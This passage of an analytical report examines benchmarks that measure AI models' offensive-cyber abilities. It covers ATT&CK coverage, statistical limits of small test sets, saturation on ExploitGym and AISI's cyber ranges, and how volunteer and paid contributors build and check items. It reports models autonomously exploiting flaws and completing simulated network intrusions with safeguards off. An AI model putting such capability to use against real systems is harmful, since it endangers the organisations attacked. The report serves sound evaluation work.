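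Coverage also depends on how the challenges are labelled. The paper's list of challenges includes only 13 different tactics, because Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion appear twice each and Resource Development, the preparation of tools and infrastructure before an attack, is missing. The cause seems to be a challenge in which the agent signs a program with a key it has created. The list puts it under Defense Evasion, but elsewhere the paper gives it the number T1587, which belongs to a Resource Development technique. With that label, the set does cover 14 tactics. Both labels are defensible, since attackers prepare signatures in advance and use them to make programs look trustworthy. Similarly, another challenge is listed under Privilege Escalation, but its number belongs to a technique for finding poorly protected passwords.

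Relabeling one item can add a whole tactic to a dataset's coverage or remove one. Test makers could reduce this problem by having several people label the items independently and publishing how often they agreed.

Even agreed labels go out of date. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, bringing the total to 15. With the corrected label, 3CB has only its debugger challenge left from the old tactic. That challenge fits Stealth better, so 3CB would now have nothing on Defense Impairment, although its challenges haven't changed. The October version has 706 entries, so 15 entries would be 2.1% of them.

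The small number of items also limits what a tester can conclude from a bad score. Suppose a tester draws 15 of the 637 entries at random, writes an item for each, and finds that a model solves none. If the model can carry out a share p of the catalogued techniques, its chance of failing all 15 is about (1 − p)¹⁵. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 18%, so 18% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. A model that scores zero might therefore still be able to carry out about 115 of the techniques. The tester would need 59 items, all failed, to lower the bound to 5%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%.

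Ten attempts at each of 15 items give a better estimate of how reliably the model solves those 15, but no information about the other 622. A middling score on so few items is also imprecise. If a model solves 9 of 15 randomly chosen items, the 95% confidence interval for its solve rate on the full set is about 32% to 84%.

These calculations make 3CB look more representative than it is, because they assume its techniques were drawn at random from the catalogue. If techniques that are easy to simulate are also easy for a model, the model's scores overstate its ability across the catalogue, and correcting for that requires data on the missing techniques.

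One item per tactic is especially weak evidence about any single tactic. By the same calculation, failing one random item is compatible with a true success rate of up to 95%. Dividing a larger set into categories can create the same problem. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent in *CRAKEN* solved 5 of 16 challenges about poorly protected passwords (31%) and 3 of 24 about hijacking a program's execution (12.5%). This is weak evidence of a difference in skill, because if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 15% of the time.

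### Skills, settings and kinds of use

*Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, separates what an attacker can do (capabilities) from the setting in which they do it (domains). The five main capabilities are gathering intelligence, building tools, using tools, staying hidden, and getting into systems. Domains include mobile phones and industrial equipment. A single list of techniques leaves out the domain, but looking for weaknesses in a public website is very different from looking for them on an office computer, even though both count as the same capability.

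This distinction is useful, but it multiplies the number of items needed. Five capabilities in four domains require 20 items at one per combination, and three levels of difficulty would raise that to 60. Irregular also says that its lists of domains and narrower skills are only examples.

The taxonomy leaves out general programming, partly because if it included every skill hackers need, there would be no obvious place to stop, and even English might count. It also leaves out planning and orchestration because they are not specific to hacking. However, Irregular acknowledges that weak planning commonly limits AI systems in this kind of work, and it monitors planning separately. Test items chosen using only the taxonomy could therefore miss planning, even though it can decide whether an attack succeeds.

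*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents MITRE's own framework for testing language models, along with three trial benchmarks. The framework takes its skills from ATT&CK and adds two dimensions, according to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*. One is whether people use the model as an adviser, alongside other attack software, or as an agent working alone. The other is the reasoning a task demands, such as planning or adapting after a mistake. A model might know a technique well enough to advise a criminal but be unable to use it alone, and an ATT&CK label does not distinguish these cases.

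One of the benchmarks is a multiple-choice test on which DeepSeek-R1 scored more than 90% in early 2025. Its short version has 30 questions on 44 techniques, so some questions must involve more than one technique. A wrong answer to one of those questions does not show which technique the model failed to understand. A longer version with 183 questions was large enough to reveal weak spots, including two password-related techniques on which models averaged below 50%.

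Kouremetis and colleagues also criticise all-or-nothing tests such as CTF tasks. Their alternative is CyberLayer, a simulated network that records how a model reaches its goal. MITRE staff told Infosecurity Magazine that they wanted to measure whether a model succeeds, how well it performs the task and how visible it is to defenders. Cyber Security News describes a scenario in which Llama 3.1 70B reached the goal in 8 steps and left 32 artefacts, while Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200. An all-or-nothing test would have given both models the same score, although Command R+'s attack would probably have been much easier to notice.

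### Starting from the attacker's costs

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started from real attacks and looked for the parts that AI could make cheaper. The Google DeepMind team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with databases of past incidents. They chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service (overloading a system to make it unavailable), based on how common each kind was, how much harm it did and how much AI was likely to help.

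The reasoning is that complex attacks have been rare partly because some steps take experts months. An AI model that makes those steps much easier changes who can attack and how often, while one that speeds up an already easy step changes little. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. Just as statisticians price the same basket of goods every year, testers could estimate the cost of the same set of attacks with each new model.

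To find the expensive stages, the team asked ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. For each stage, the experts estimated direct expenses and the working days that a typical Google security expert would need without AI. The team converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000, and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost.

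Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%. Exploitation averaged just under 10%, which is surprisingly low given how many test items cover it, although some of the work of preparing an exploit may count as weaponisation. Installation averaged 3%.

These shares suggest where to put test items. If AI made weaponisation free, the average attack would cost about 36% less, while free installation would save 3%. Once weaponisation was free, the bottleneck would move to reconnaissance, at about 30% of the remaining cost, so the test would need new weights as models improved.

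The estimates are rough. For six of the attacks, only one expert made the estimate, and a second reviewed it. The average cost of the last stage was $525,000, but it falls to $16,500 without the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Using a Google expert as the standard is a bigger problem. Installation may take such an expert very little time but be too hard for a beginner, and much of the worry about AI is that it will help beginners.

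Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 unpublished challenges from the library of Pattern Labs (now Irregular) to match the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now long out of date, solved 11 of them. It solved 40% of the challenges about staying hidden, 30% of those about developing malware, 11% of those about gathering information and 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages would fit groups of 15, 10, 9 and 16 challenges. If so, the 11% for gathering information is one success in nine, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43%.

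The paper also reports success rates rather than costs, so someone still has to judge how much money a 30% success rate in malware development would save an attacker. Phishing is one of the seven kinds of attack, but none of the three types of challenge the paper describes requires the model to deceive a person. 3CB has much the same gap, although its method of choosing items is very different. People are difficult to simulate, so phishing can be nearly absent from the tests even when it is common in real attacks.

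### Equal coverage or concentration

The designs of 3CB and the DeepMind framework reflect a disagreement about coverage. Testers who spread their items evenly over a catalogue do not have to predict where AI will help attackers. Concentrating on bottlenecks can reveal more about the steps that probably matter most, but testers may choose the wrong bottlenecks.

Developers' own definitions of danger levels favour concentrating tests on bottlenecks. OpenAI's "High" level refers to existing bottlenecks, so applying it requires testing them. The AI company Magic has a threshold that is even closer to DeepMind's approach. As Jackson and colleagues quote it, one sign of a critical model is that it cuts an expert attacker's cost of discovering new flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by a factor of at least ten. An average over all the ATT&CK tactics would not show whether a model had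 reached that threshold.

However, DeepMind's results also give a good reason for broad coverage. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at staying hidden, a skill that Rodriguez and colleagues say existing evaluations often overlook. A dataset focused on software exploitation, where the model did worst, would have missed this. Attackers can also change their methods to use whatever AI does well, so future attacks by agents may not have the same bottlenecks as past attacks by humans.

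Suppose a team can write 70 items across the seven stages. It could write ten for each stage, or divide the items in proportion to the cost shares that DeepMind's experts estimated. The table shows the highest true success rate consistent with failing every item in a stage, using the same 95% bound as before.

| Stage | Items, equal split | Upper bound | Items, split by cost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
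| Weaponisation | 10 | 26% | 25 | 11% |
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 26% | 13 | 21% |
| Installation | 10 | 26% | 2 | 78% |

Splitting the items by cost gives much stronger evidence about weaponisation but almost none about installation. For most purposes, the best compromise is probably to put enough items in every part to notice a surprising result, and the rest on the suspected bottlenecks. Publishing the score for each part is at least as important as the split, because readers who disagree about the bottlenecks can then apply their own weights.

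### Separate steps and whole attacks

A model could pass a test of every technique in ATT&CK and still be unable to carry out an attack. When an item tests a single technique, the model doesn't have to choose which technique to use or where. In 3CB's challenge on moving between machines, for example, the agent starts where the connection it needs is already open. In a real network, it would have to reach that point, notice the connection and decide to use it. A careless early step there can also alert the defenders and close off a route the agent needs later.

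Even if the agent knows the right order, its success rates on separate steps do not determine how often it will complete the whole attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the agent succeeds at each of them in 90% of networks. It completes the attack in 90% of networks if all ten steps fail in the same difficult tenth, in about 35% if the failures are independent, and in none if each step fails in a different tenth.

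*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites CAIBench, a collection of tests that includes cyber ranges, as evidence that results on isolated tasks do not reliably predict success in a whole operation. Irregular has built its own benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, around dependencies between steps.

A failure to chain steps together may be easy to fix. Researchers at Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University gave general-purpose models a toolkit called Incalmo, which translates a model's plan into specific commands. Models using it succeeded in multistage attacks on simulated networks with dozens of machines.

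Models have also quickly become better at chaining steps. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, gave half of its participants access to models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In general, the models made no statistically significant difference to how often people completed three attacks from start to finish. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A test maker who relied on the earlier result would have been badly wrong within a year.

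Ranges directly test whether a model can chain the steps of an attack, but their coverage is poor. The 32 steps of The Last Ones belong to one attack on one simulated network. For estimating how well a model would do against companies in general, the whole range counts as a single item, however many times it is run. A broad sample would need many ranges with different software, layouts and defences, and each takes far more work to build than a CTF task.

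## Difficulty and saturation

Even a dataset that covers every stage of an attack can be useless for comparing two models if both solve all of its tasks or none of them. A task's difficulty always depends on who is solving it, because difficulty means how unlikely they are to succeed or how long they need. Test makers mostly measure difficulty against competition teams, a typical expert or other models, and each of these standards can mislead.

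### Measures of difficulty

Cybench measures difficulty by the fastest human team's solving time. This measure is based on what people did, but it depends on the size of the contest as well as on the task. If each team's solving time followed an exponential distribution with an average of ten hours, the fastest of 10 teams would need an hour on average, and the fastest of 100 would need six minutes. Teams also choose what to work on, so an easy task that few people find interesting can go unsolved for hours.

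Expert working time is closer to what an attacker would have to pay for, but it is usually an estimate, and work that takes a person a long time may not be hard for a model. AISI estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours for one reverse-engineering task, working out what a compiled program does. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds.

Testers can also run several models on every item and call an item hard if most of them fail. This takes little human work, but the rating applies only to those models, with the scaffold and budget they had. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tested models on 898 flaws in real software. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of them and GPT-5.5 solved 120, but Mythos Preview failed on 29 of the items that GPT-5.5 solved. A team that used Mythos Preview as its standard would have rated all 29 as hard. GPT-5.5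 also solved more of the flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by 22 to 12, so no single ranking of items by difficulty would be right for both models.

An item that every reference model fails may be very hard or broken. Only a working solution can show which, and the hardest items may not have one.

### What saturation hides

A dataset is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 40 items, so it solves 20 on average. A gain of 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies its odds of solving each item by ten, which raises the average to about 36. The next 400 points add about three items, and the 400 after that add about a third of an item, which would be almost impossible to detect in the results.

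If a model solves all 40 items in one attempt each, its true success rate on similar items is at least 93%, with 95% confidence. But that result is no evidence of how it would do on harder items. A saturated dataset can still identify weak models, because a model that solves only a fifth as many items as the leading models is clearly behind them, provided the testers tried hard to elicit its abilities.

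When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that no public test of exploitation, the step from a flaw to a working attack, was hard enough for the model. The company instead had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and build attacks on them. This was impressive evidence of ability, but it did not produce a score to compare with other models'.

Keeping a dataset private does not prevent saturation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on the company's own challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. On evasion (avoiding detection), it scored 52%, compared with 51%. GPT-6 Astra's three scores average 84%, but all the remaining room for improvement is in evasion, so a later model could become much better at exploitation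 without any change in its average.

### ExploitGym

ExploitGym was one of two harder public tests of exploitation that appeared within about a month of Anthropic's difficulty. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy had started on a prototype when one of CyberGym's authors gave a talk there, and the two discovered that their groups were planning the same thing. The joint project, led from the University of California, Berkeley, took about three months to publish. Some of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the academics designed the test.

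Each item contains a program with a known flaw, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to use these to build an attack that runs code without permission, and prove that the attack worked by retrieving a protected flag.

The largest group, 520 items, comes from 161 open-source projects. Most of these flaws come from CyberGym, which took them from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually feeds programs malformed input to see what makes them fail. OSS-Fuzz adds checks that stop a program at its first memory error. Those checks would also have stopped any attack, so the team rebuilt every program without them. The team also added flaws that people had found in other ways, such as by reading the code. These came without an input that triggered them, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for each and the team checked it by hand.

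Another 185 items are flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The team started with 403 candidates and kept those where it could rebuild the old version and confirm that the input still triggered the flaw. The remaining 193 items are flaws in the Linux kernel. Some came from complete attacks that people had submitted to a Google programme, and the team reduced each attack to an input that only triggers the flaw. The others came from automated testing.

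A run counts as a success only if the agent retrieves the flag by using the flaw in the item. A second AI agent reads the record of each run to check this. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt per item, with a two-hour limit and no safeguards, and the programs' standard defences were off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful items with the defences on.

| Model | Flags retrieved | Successes | Successes with defences on |
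|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% in successes but only 8% in flags. Successes, the stricter count, are better for comparing models on the same problem, but flags are probably a better measure of whether a model can break into a program.

The two models' results were also judged slightly differently. A judge based on Claude was the only check on Mythos Preview's runs. That judge agreed with independent human labels on 56 of 58 runs. Its two mistakes were among the 28 runs whose attacks used an unrelated flaw, so it wrongly accepted about 7% of such attacks. If it accepted the same share of Mythos Preview's attacks on unrelated flaws, about five of the model's 157 successes would be mistakes, far too few to explain its lead of 37.

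The time limit matters more, because a short one can make a strong model look closer to a weak one than it is. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped at about 15 successes, nearly all of them in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new items well after two hours.

Scores have risen quickly since May, when Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 items (17.5%). OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a success rate of 42.4% for that model, which would be about 381 items. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards scored 30.4%. Some of the increase may be due to OpenAI removing the time limit for its own models, although it says this made little difference.

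The highest possible score on ExploitGym is unknown, because the team does not have a working attack for every item and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. In May, all the models' runs combined, including the six-hour ones, solved 239 items. GPT-6 Astra has since solved more than that alone. If only half of the items can be solved, a score of 42.4% is already 85% of the maximum. Scores would then soon stop rising, and people could wrongly conclude that the models had reached their limit.

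### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Models have overtaken AISI's ranges even faster. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 the following month, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. The Last Ones was weakly defended and contained a planted attack route, so AISI had obvious ways to make its next ranges harder.

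Zero Energy, the hardest of these, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI followed many standard defensive practices, such as working out the likely threats in advance. Designing, building and securing the range took five months. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin.

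Models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A range's success rate is most useful while models solve it some of the time, but none of these three models had a success rate between 0% and 100% in completed runs.

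Time and cost can still distinguish models after that. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 are from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. No human attackers tried the range for comparison. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network, which is a different task from breaking into it.

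With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is at least 78%, with 95% confidence, but only under the conditions of the test. The models had their safeguards switched off. The range had automated security controls but no security team, and a real team might well have noticed an intrusion in 15 hours. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

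The most important caveat for judging difficulty is probably a configuration error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version. The results on The Last Ones and Zero Energy show rapid progress, but they don't measure its rate because AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

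AISI's newer ranges are still useful for testing models that are some way behind the leaders. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight Chinese model with an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. The two performed about equally well, and neither completed AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. If that gap holds, a range that the leaders have just saturated can be used to track open-weight models for roughly another half a year, which is valuable because nobody can recall these models after release.

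### Can the tests keep up?

In May 2026, the best model solved 17.5% of ExploitGym, so not all public hacking tests were saturated. Some people in the industry nevertheless think public tests are no longer useful. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered these tests "totally saturated" and "useless", Constantin reports. That may have been roughly right about the CTF sets of 2025, but Armadin has a commercial interest in the claim because it uses AI to attack clients' systems at their request. Stanford University's AI Index, which has no such product to sell, makes the more moderate point that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months.

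One response to saturation is to write harder items or make existing ones harder. For example, turning on the standard defences in ExploitGym cut Mythos Preview's successes from 157 to 45. Stricter scoring also makes a test harder. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* presents 100 private web-security exercises, each with four stages, and an agent gets credit only if it completes all four. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. BB Arena's makers also sell exercises for training AI, so they benefit when models do poorly on the test.

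The 22% score is closer to saturation than it seems, because small gains at each stage compound, as they do on a cyber range. If the stages were independent and equally hard, going from about 68% to 90% per stage would raise the score from 22% to 66%. Writing harder items has a more basic limit, because authors eventually can't solve their own items and so can't tell whether they are hard or impossible.

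Another response is to keep replacing the items. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the flaws in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on the replacement and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI says a limit on the number of turns partly explains Sol's score, which was 11.5% with looser limits. The new items separated the two models again, but Astra's fall from 100% to 39% does not show how much it had relied on familiar flaws, because the new ones may be harder.

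The main drawback of renewing a dataset is that scores on this year's items can't be compared with scores on last year's by themselves. To compare them, testers have to run old models on the new items or keep some old items, which are increasingly likely to be in the training data.

Larger environments are the most realistic option, but Zero Energy shows that five months of expert work may not delay saturation at all. Adding defenders would make ranges harder. Alias Robotics sells "dynamic cyber ranges", in which a defending AI responds to the attacking one, and the company's *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* calls them the only viable way to keep up. The idea is promising because the defender can improve along with the attacker. But an attacker's score would depend on which defender it faced, so testers would need to keep a fixed version of the defender to compare models over time.

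### What volunteers could afford

A volunteer community is unlikely to build anything like Zero Energy, which needed a specialist security firm and a review by a government agency. A community with a sponsor could perhaps rent a large range instead, since SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios with hosting included in *Cyber Ranges for AI*. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would come to about $2,000, so the models would not be the main expense.

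A small academic collaboration could build ExploitGym in months, but running it is expensive. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per item, or about $31,000 for one pass through all 898 items. Volunteers could run a random sample of 100 items for about $3,500, and a score of around 13% would then have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

Renewing a dataset suits volunteers best, because newly disclosed flaws provide a steady supply of material and each person can prepare one item. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes one programmer's attempt to do this alone, using bugs that Mythos had found in real software. The programmer takes the code from just before each fix and tests whether other models can find the bug unaided. Claude did most of the work of building the set and vetted the bugs, with some spot checks by the programmer.

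That set had nine items in May 2026, too few to compare models of similar ability. If a larger group of 100 people each prepared one item from a recent vulnerability, and 46% of the items passed checking, as with ExploitGym's V8 candidates, they would have about 46 new items, slightly more than all of Cybench. They would also need people able to check the contributors' work.

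## Who writes the items and how they are checked

Many volunteers can write items quickly, but someone then has to check that each one works. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has paid outsiders to write tasks. In *Bounty*, its first call for submissions, METR described quality assurance as the main difficulty in assessing tasks and told contributors to expect it to be a substantial part of their work.

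Contributing to a test set can mean writing a new item, adapting a published test so that others can run it, or just attempting an item to see whether it works.

### An unpaid open call

After building the 15 challenges in the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, Apart Research asked the community to extend the set to all 637 entries in the ATT&CK catalogue. Under the repository's short instructions, a contributor thinks of a task, writes a file that defines it, checks that they can finish it themselves and adds at least one prompt for the model. They then send a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or reject. The instructions include nothing about payment, secrecy or testing by anyone other than the task's author, and an accepted task becomes public immediately.

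Hardly anyone seems to have contributed. In April 2026, about a year and a half after the paper came out, the repository had eight commits (saved sets of changes). One commit can add many files, so this does not prove that nobody contributed, but a group of volunteers adding 622 new challenges would almost certainly have made more commits.

New challenges that followed the guidelines would also be too easy now. Under the guidelines, a model at about GPT-4's level should be able to complete each task in around 20 steps. In a single pass, GPT-4o solved about 82% of the 11 tasks in an adapted version of *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*. One of those tasks is a programming exercise about factorials, which has little to do with hacking.

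Academic incentives may be part of the explanation, because a researcher can publish a paper about a new benchmark but gets little credit for adding a challenge to someone else's. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers that described 18 hacking agents and the testbeds used to evaluate them. Only one of the papers relied entirely on benchmarks built by others. Happe and Cito recommend that researchers extend existing testbeds instead, but the example of 3CB suggests that inviting contributions is not enough to get them.

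### METR's bounty

METR paid at least $300 for each hour it estimated a professional would need to complete a task, plus a bonus of up to 50% for especially good tasks. It paid out more than $100,000 in all. At the base rate, $100,000 would pay for about 330 hours of tasks, or roughly 40 to 55 tasks of METR's preferred length of six to eight hours.

METR set strict requirements for the tasks it paid for. Its *Desiderata* rules out tasks with a publicly available solution, such as those from picoCTF, an educational hacking competition whose problems and solutions are easy to find online. It suggests using unreleased challenges from another competition instead, which requires the organisers' help. METR also required tasks to be safe to run, and preferred tasks that looked safe so that models would not refuse them.

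METR paid contributors for tasks, but it was unlikely to accept tasks that involved persuading people, because it found them very difficult to score objectively. The payments therefore did not fill the known gap in phishing coverage that 3CB and DeepMind's challenges had left.

METR's *Introduction* set strict secrecy rules. Contributors had to keep their tasks off the public web, set shared files to private and turn off ChatGPT's chat history. They could use other AI assistants only if they made sure the provider would not train on their data. METR had to trust every author and tester to follow these rules, and one careless upload could spoil a task that had cost thousands of dollars.

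METR stopped accepting submissions in November 2024. Its *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason, but invites people to develop tasks as contractors. This would make sense if checking strangers' work had taken too much effort, since an organisation can train a few contractors and learn how far to trust each of them.

### Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a shared collection of tests that run on Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. It includes Cybench and the 11-task version of 3CB. Its users include AISI, CAISI and METR, according to a funding request by Inspect Evals.

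*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the repository's maintainers organised its volunteers, most of whom adapted tests that other people had published. Volunteers joined five-week cohorts of five to ten engineers under one manager, and gained experience in return. They wrote a plan, had it reviewed, adapted the test and checked a partner's work. The maintainers kept a list of tests they wanted, and gave extra weight to the areas that the collection covered least.

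An adapted test had to give results within 5% of the original's. This check can find mistakes in the adaptation, but not in the original test, because an accurate copy of a broken item passes. Volunteers also often ran only 10 to 20% of a test's items to save money, which made the check weaker. For a set the size of Cybench, that is four to eight tasks, so one different result changes the score by at least 12.5 percentage points. Abbas and colleagues recognised that small sets of agent tasks were a problem, and required contributors to read the logs for faults that were easy to fix.

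The collection grew from more than 70 tests in mid-2025 to more than 120 in May 2026, when the maintainers stopped accepting code for new ones. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that full checks on every submission created too much friction and did not scale. Authors now keep a test in their own repository and apply for a listing, which requires a public repository, a fixed version of the code and tasks that can run. An AI reviewer also looks for malicious code, which is sensible because running a test means running code written by someone else.

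Inspect Evals no longer requires tests to follow its maintainers' guidelines on validity and scoring to be listed. It plans to show how well each test follows them and let users decide how much that matters. This makes it easier to share a test, but leaves more of the checking to users, who may have less time and expertise than the maintainers.

Even before the change, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gave priority to tests from major AI companies, academic groups and well-known safety organisations. The maintainers generally turned down tests that individuals had designed alone and nobody else had published or adopted. The nonprofit that now maintains the collection restricts repairs too. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, it takes changes only from people it has approved in advance, and asks everyone else to report faults and upload logs that demonstrate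 them.

### Competition problems and training machines

Cybench and NYU CTF Bench reuse problems from hacking competitions, which lets test makers avoid recruiting contributors. The people who wrote these problems wanted to run a good contest, and the players did much of the checking for free. A problem that several teams solved was solvable at the time of the contest. Test makers still have to confirm that it works in its new environment, and they cannot keep it secret because solutions are often already online.

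Many researchers also reuse practice machines, which are deliberately vulnerable computers for training security professionals. Happe and Cito found that the documentation of these machines often leaves out some of the flaws. One team tested agents on a machine called lin.security, but the agents kept taking the same easy route, so the other flaws went untested. The team later built a set of machines that each had one type of flaw.

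Testers also cannot calculate coverage when the list of flaws is incomplete. Another practice environment, GOAD, simulates a company network with five servers and 30 user accounts. Its partial documentation indicates dozens of possible attack paths, but there is no authoritative list. A tester can therefore count the accounts an agent took over, but cannot calculate what share of the network's weaknesses the agent found.

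Commercial training platforms may change the software on a machine without notice, and they typically do not publish instructions for rebuilding it. As a result, a researcher may be unable to repeat an experiment a year later.

### A tournament to test the tasks

AutoHack is a platform for multi-stage hacking challenges. Its developers wanted outsiders to test the challenges, not write them, and announced a private tournament for the winter of 2024 with $10,000 in prizes. Security experts had to apply for a place, and prizes would go to those who solved challenges fastest with the fewest hints. The prize money would have bought only about 33 hours of tasks at METR's base rate.

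A contest is a good way to find faults in the items, because players racing to finish will use any route quicker than the intended one. They also have a reason to keep a shortcut secret until the contest is over, so the organisers need to record what players do and not rely on their reports.

AutoHack builds each challenge automatically by drawing every stage from a pool of dozens of options. This produces far more challenges than a team could write by hand, but a fault in one option affects every challenge that uses it. Suppose a challenge has five stages, each drawn from its own pool of 24 options, and one option in each pool is broken. About 19% of challenges, or 1 − (23/24)⁵, would have at least one broken stage, but the developers could fix them all by repairing five options.

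### Do more contributors improve coverage?

A larger group of contributors knows about more subjects than a small team, but coverage improves only if they write about subjects others have neglected. Volunteers tend to choose subjects they know and enjoy. Even if they chose at random, they would often pick the same ones.

If volunteers wrote 637 challenges for 3CB, each about a randomly chosen ATT&CK entry, they would cover on average only about 63% of the catalogue's 637 entries, because many would pick entries that others had already covered. Covering the whole catalogue this way would take about 4,500 challenges on average, compared with 637 if someone assigned the entries.

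Writers' preferences for some entries reduce coverage further. If 90% of the challenges were about the more popular half of the catalogue, 637 challenges would cover only about 51% of the entries. Doubling the number of challenges would raise this to 65%, but two-thirds of the entries in the less popular half would still have no challenge.

Some organisers tried to steer contributors towards gaps in coverage. METR's first call offered a possible bonus for tasks that tested an important ability it had not covered well, and Abbas and colleagues' list of wanted tests served a similar purpose. This only works if organisers know what is missing. Happe and Cito found that test makers commonly matched their tasks to a scheme such as ATT&CK, but that none of them showed how much of the field their tasks covered, so a volunteer would have to work out the gaps alone.

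More contributors can improve a dataset's coverage if the organiser publishes a list of gaps and either assigns them or pays extra for items that fill them. Otherwise, most of the new items will probably cover subjects already in the dataset. Even with these measures, some gaps will probably remain, such as attacks that require deceiving a person.

### What an item needs to pass

Before using an item, testers should know that a competent person can solve it with only the instructions and tools the agent will have. They should also know that it can't be solved without the skill they want to measure, and that the grader accepts correct solutions and rejects everything else.

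3CB's instructions call for only the author to solve the task. The author's success is weak evidence that others can solve it, because authors may not notice that they are relying on something the task's instructions leave out. METR's *Quality Assurance* instead calls for a skilled tester who knows nothing about the task except its prompt. The tester has the same resources as the agent and logs the time spent and any problems.

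METR's system had two weaknesses. First, a task's author and tester divided the bounty however they liked, so the tester could lose money by reporting that the task was beyond repair. METR reduced this risk by carrying out some test runs itself. Second, as a practical compromise, METR allowed a faster check for very long tasks, even though these have the most places for something to go wrong. In this check, the tester could read the instructions, describe an approach and get hints or partial solutions.

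An agent may be unable to solve an item that a human has solved. METR warned that a website might block an agent running on a cloud server, or that a task might need a type of program that the agent's scaffold could not operate. Happe and Cito add that some real attacks work only part of the time and can crash the target. A human tester would restart the machine and try again, but an agent that cannot restart it fails for a reason unrelated to its skill. Expensive environments can also have faults, such as the configuration error in AISI's Zero Energy.

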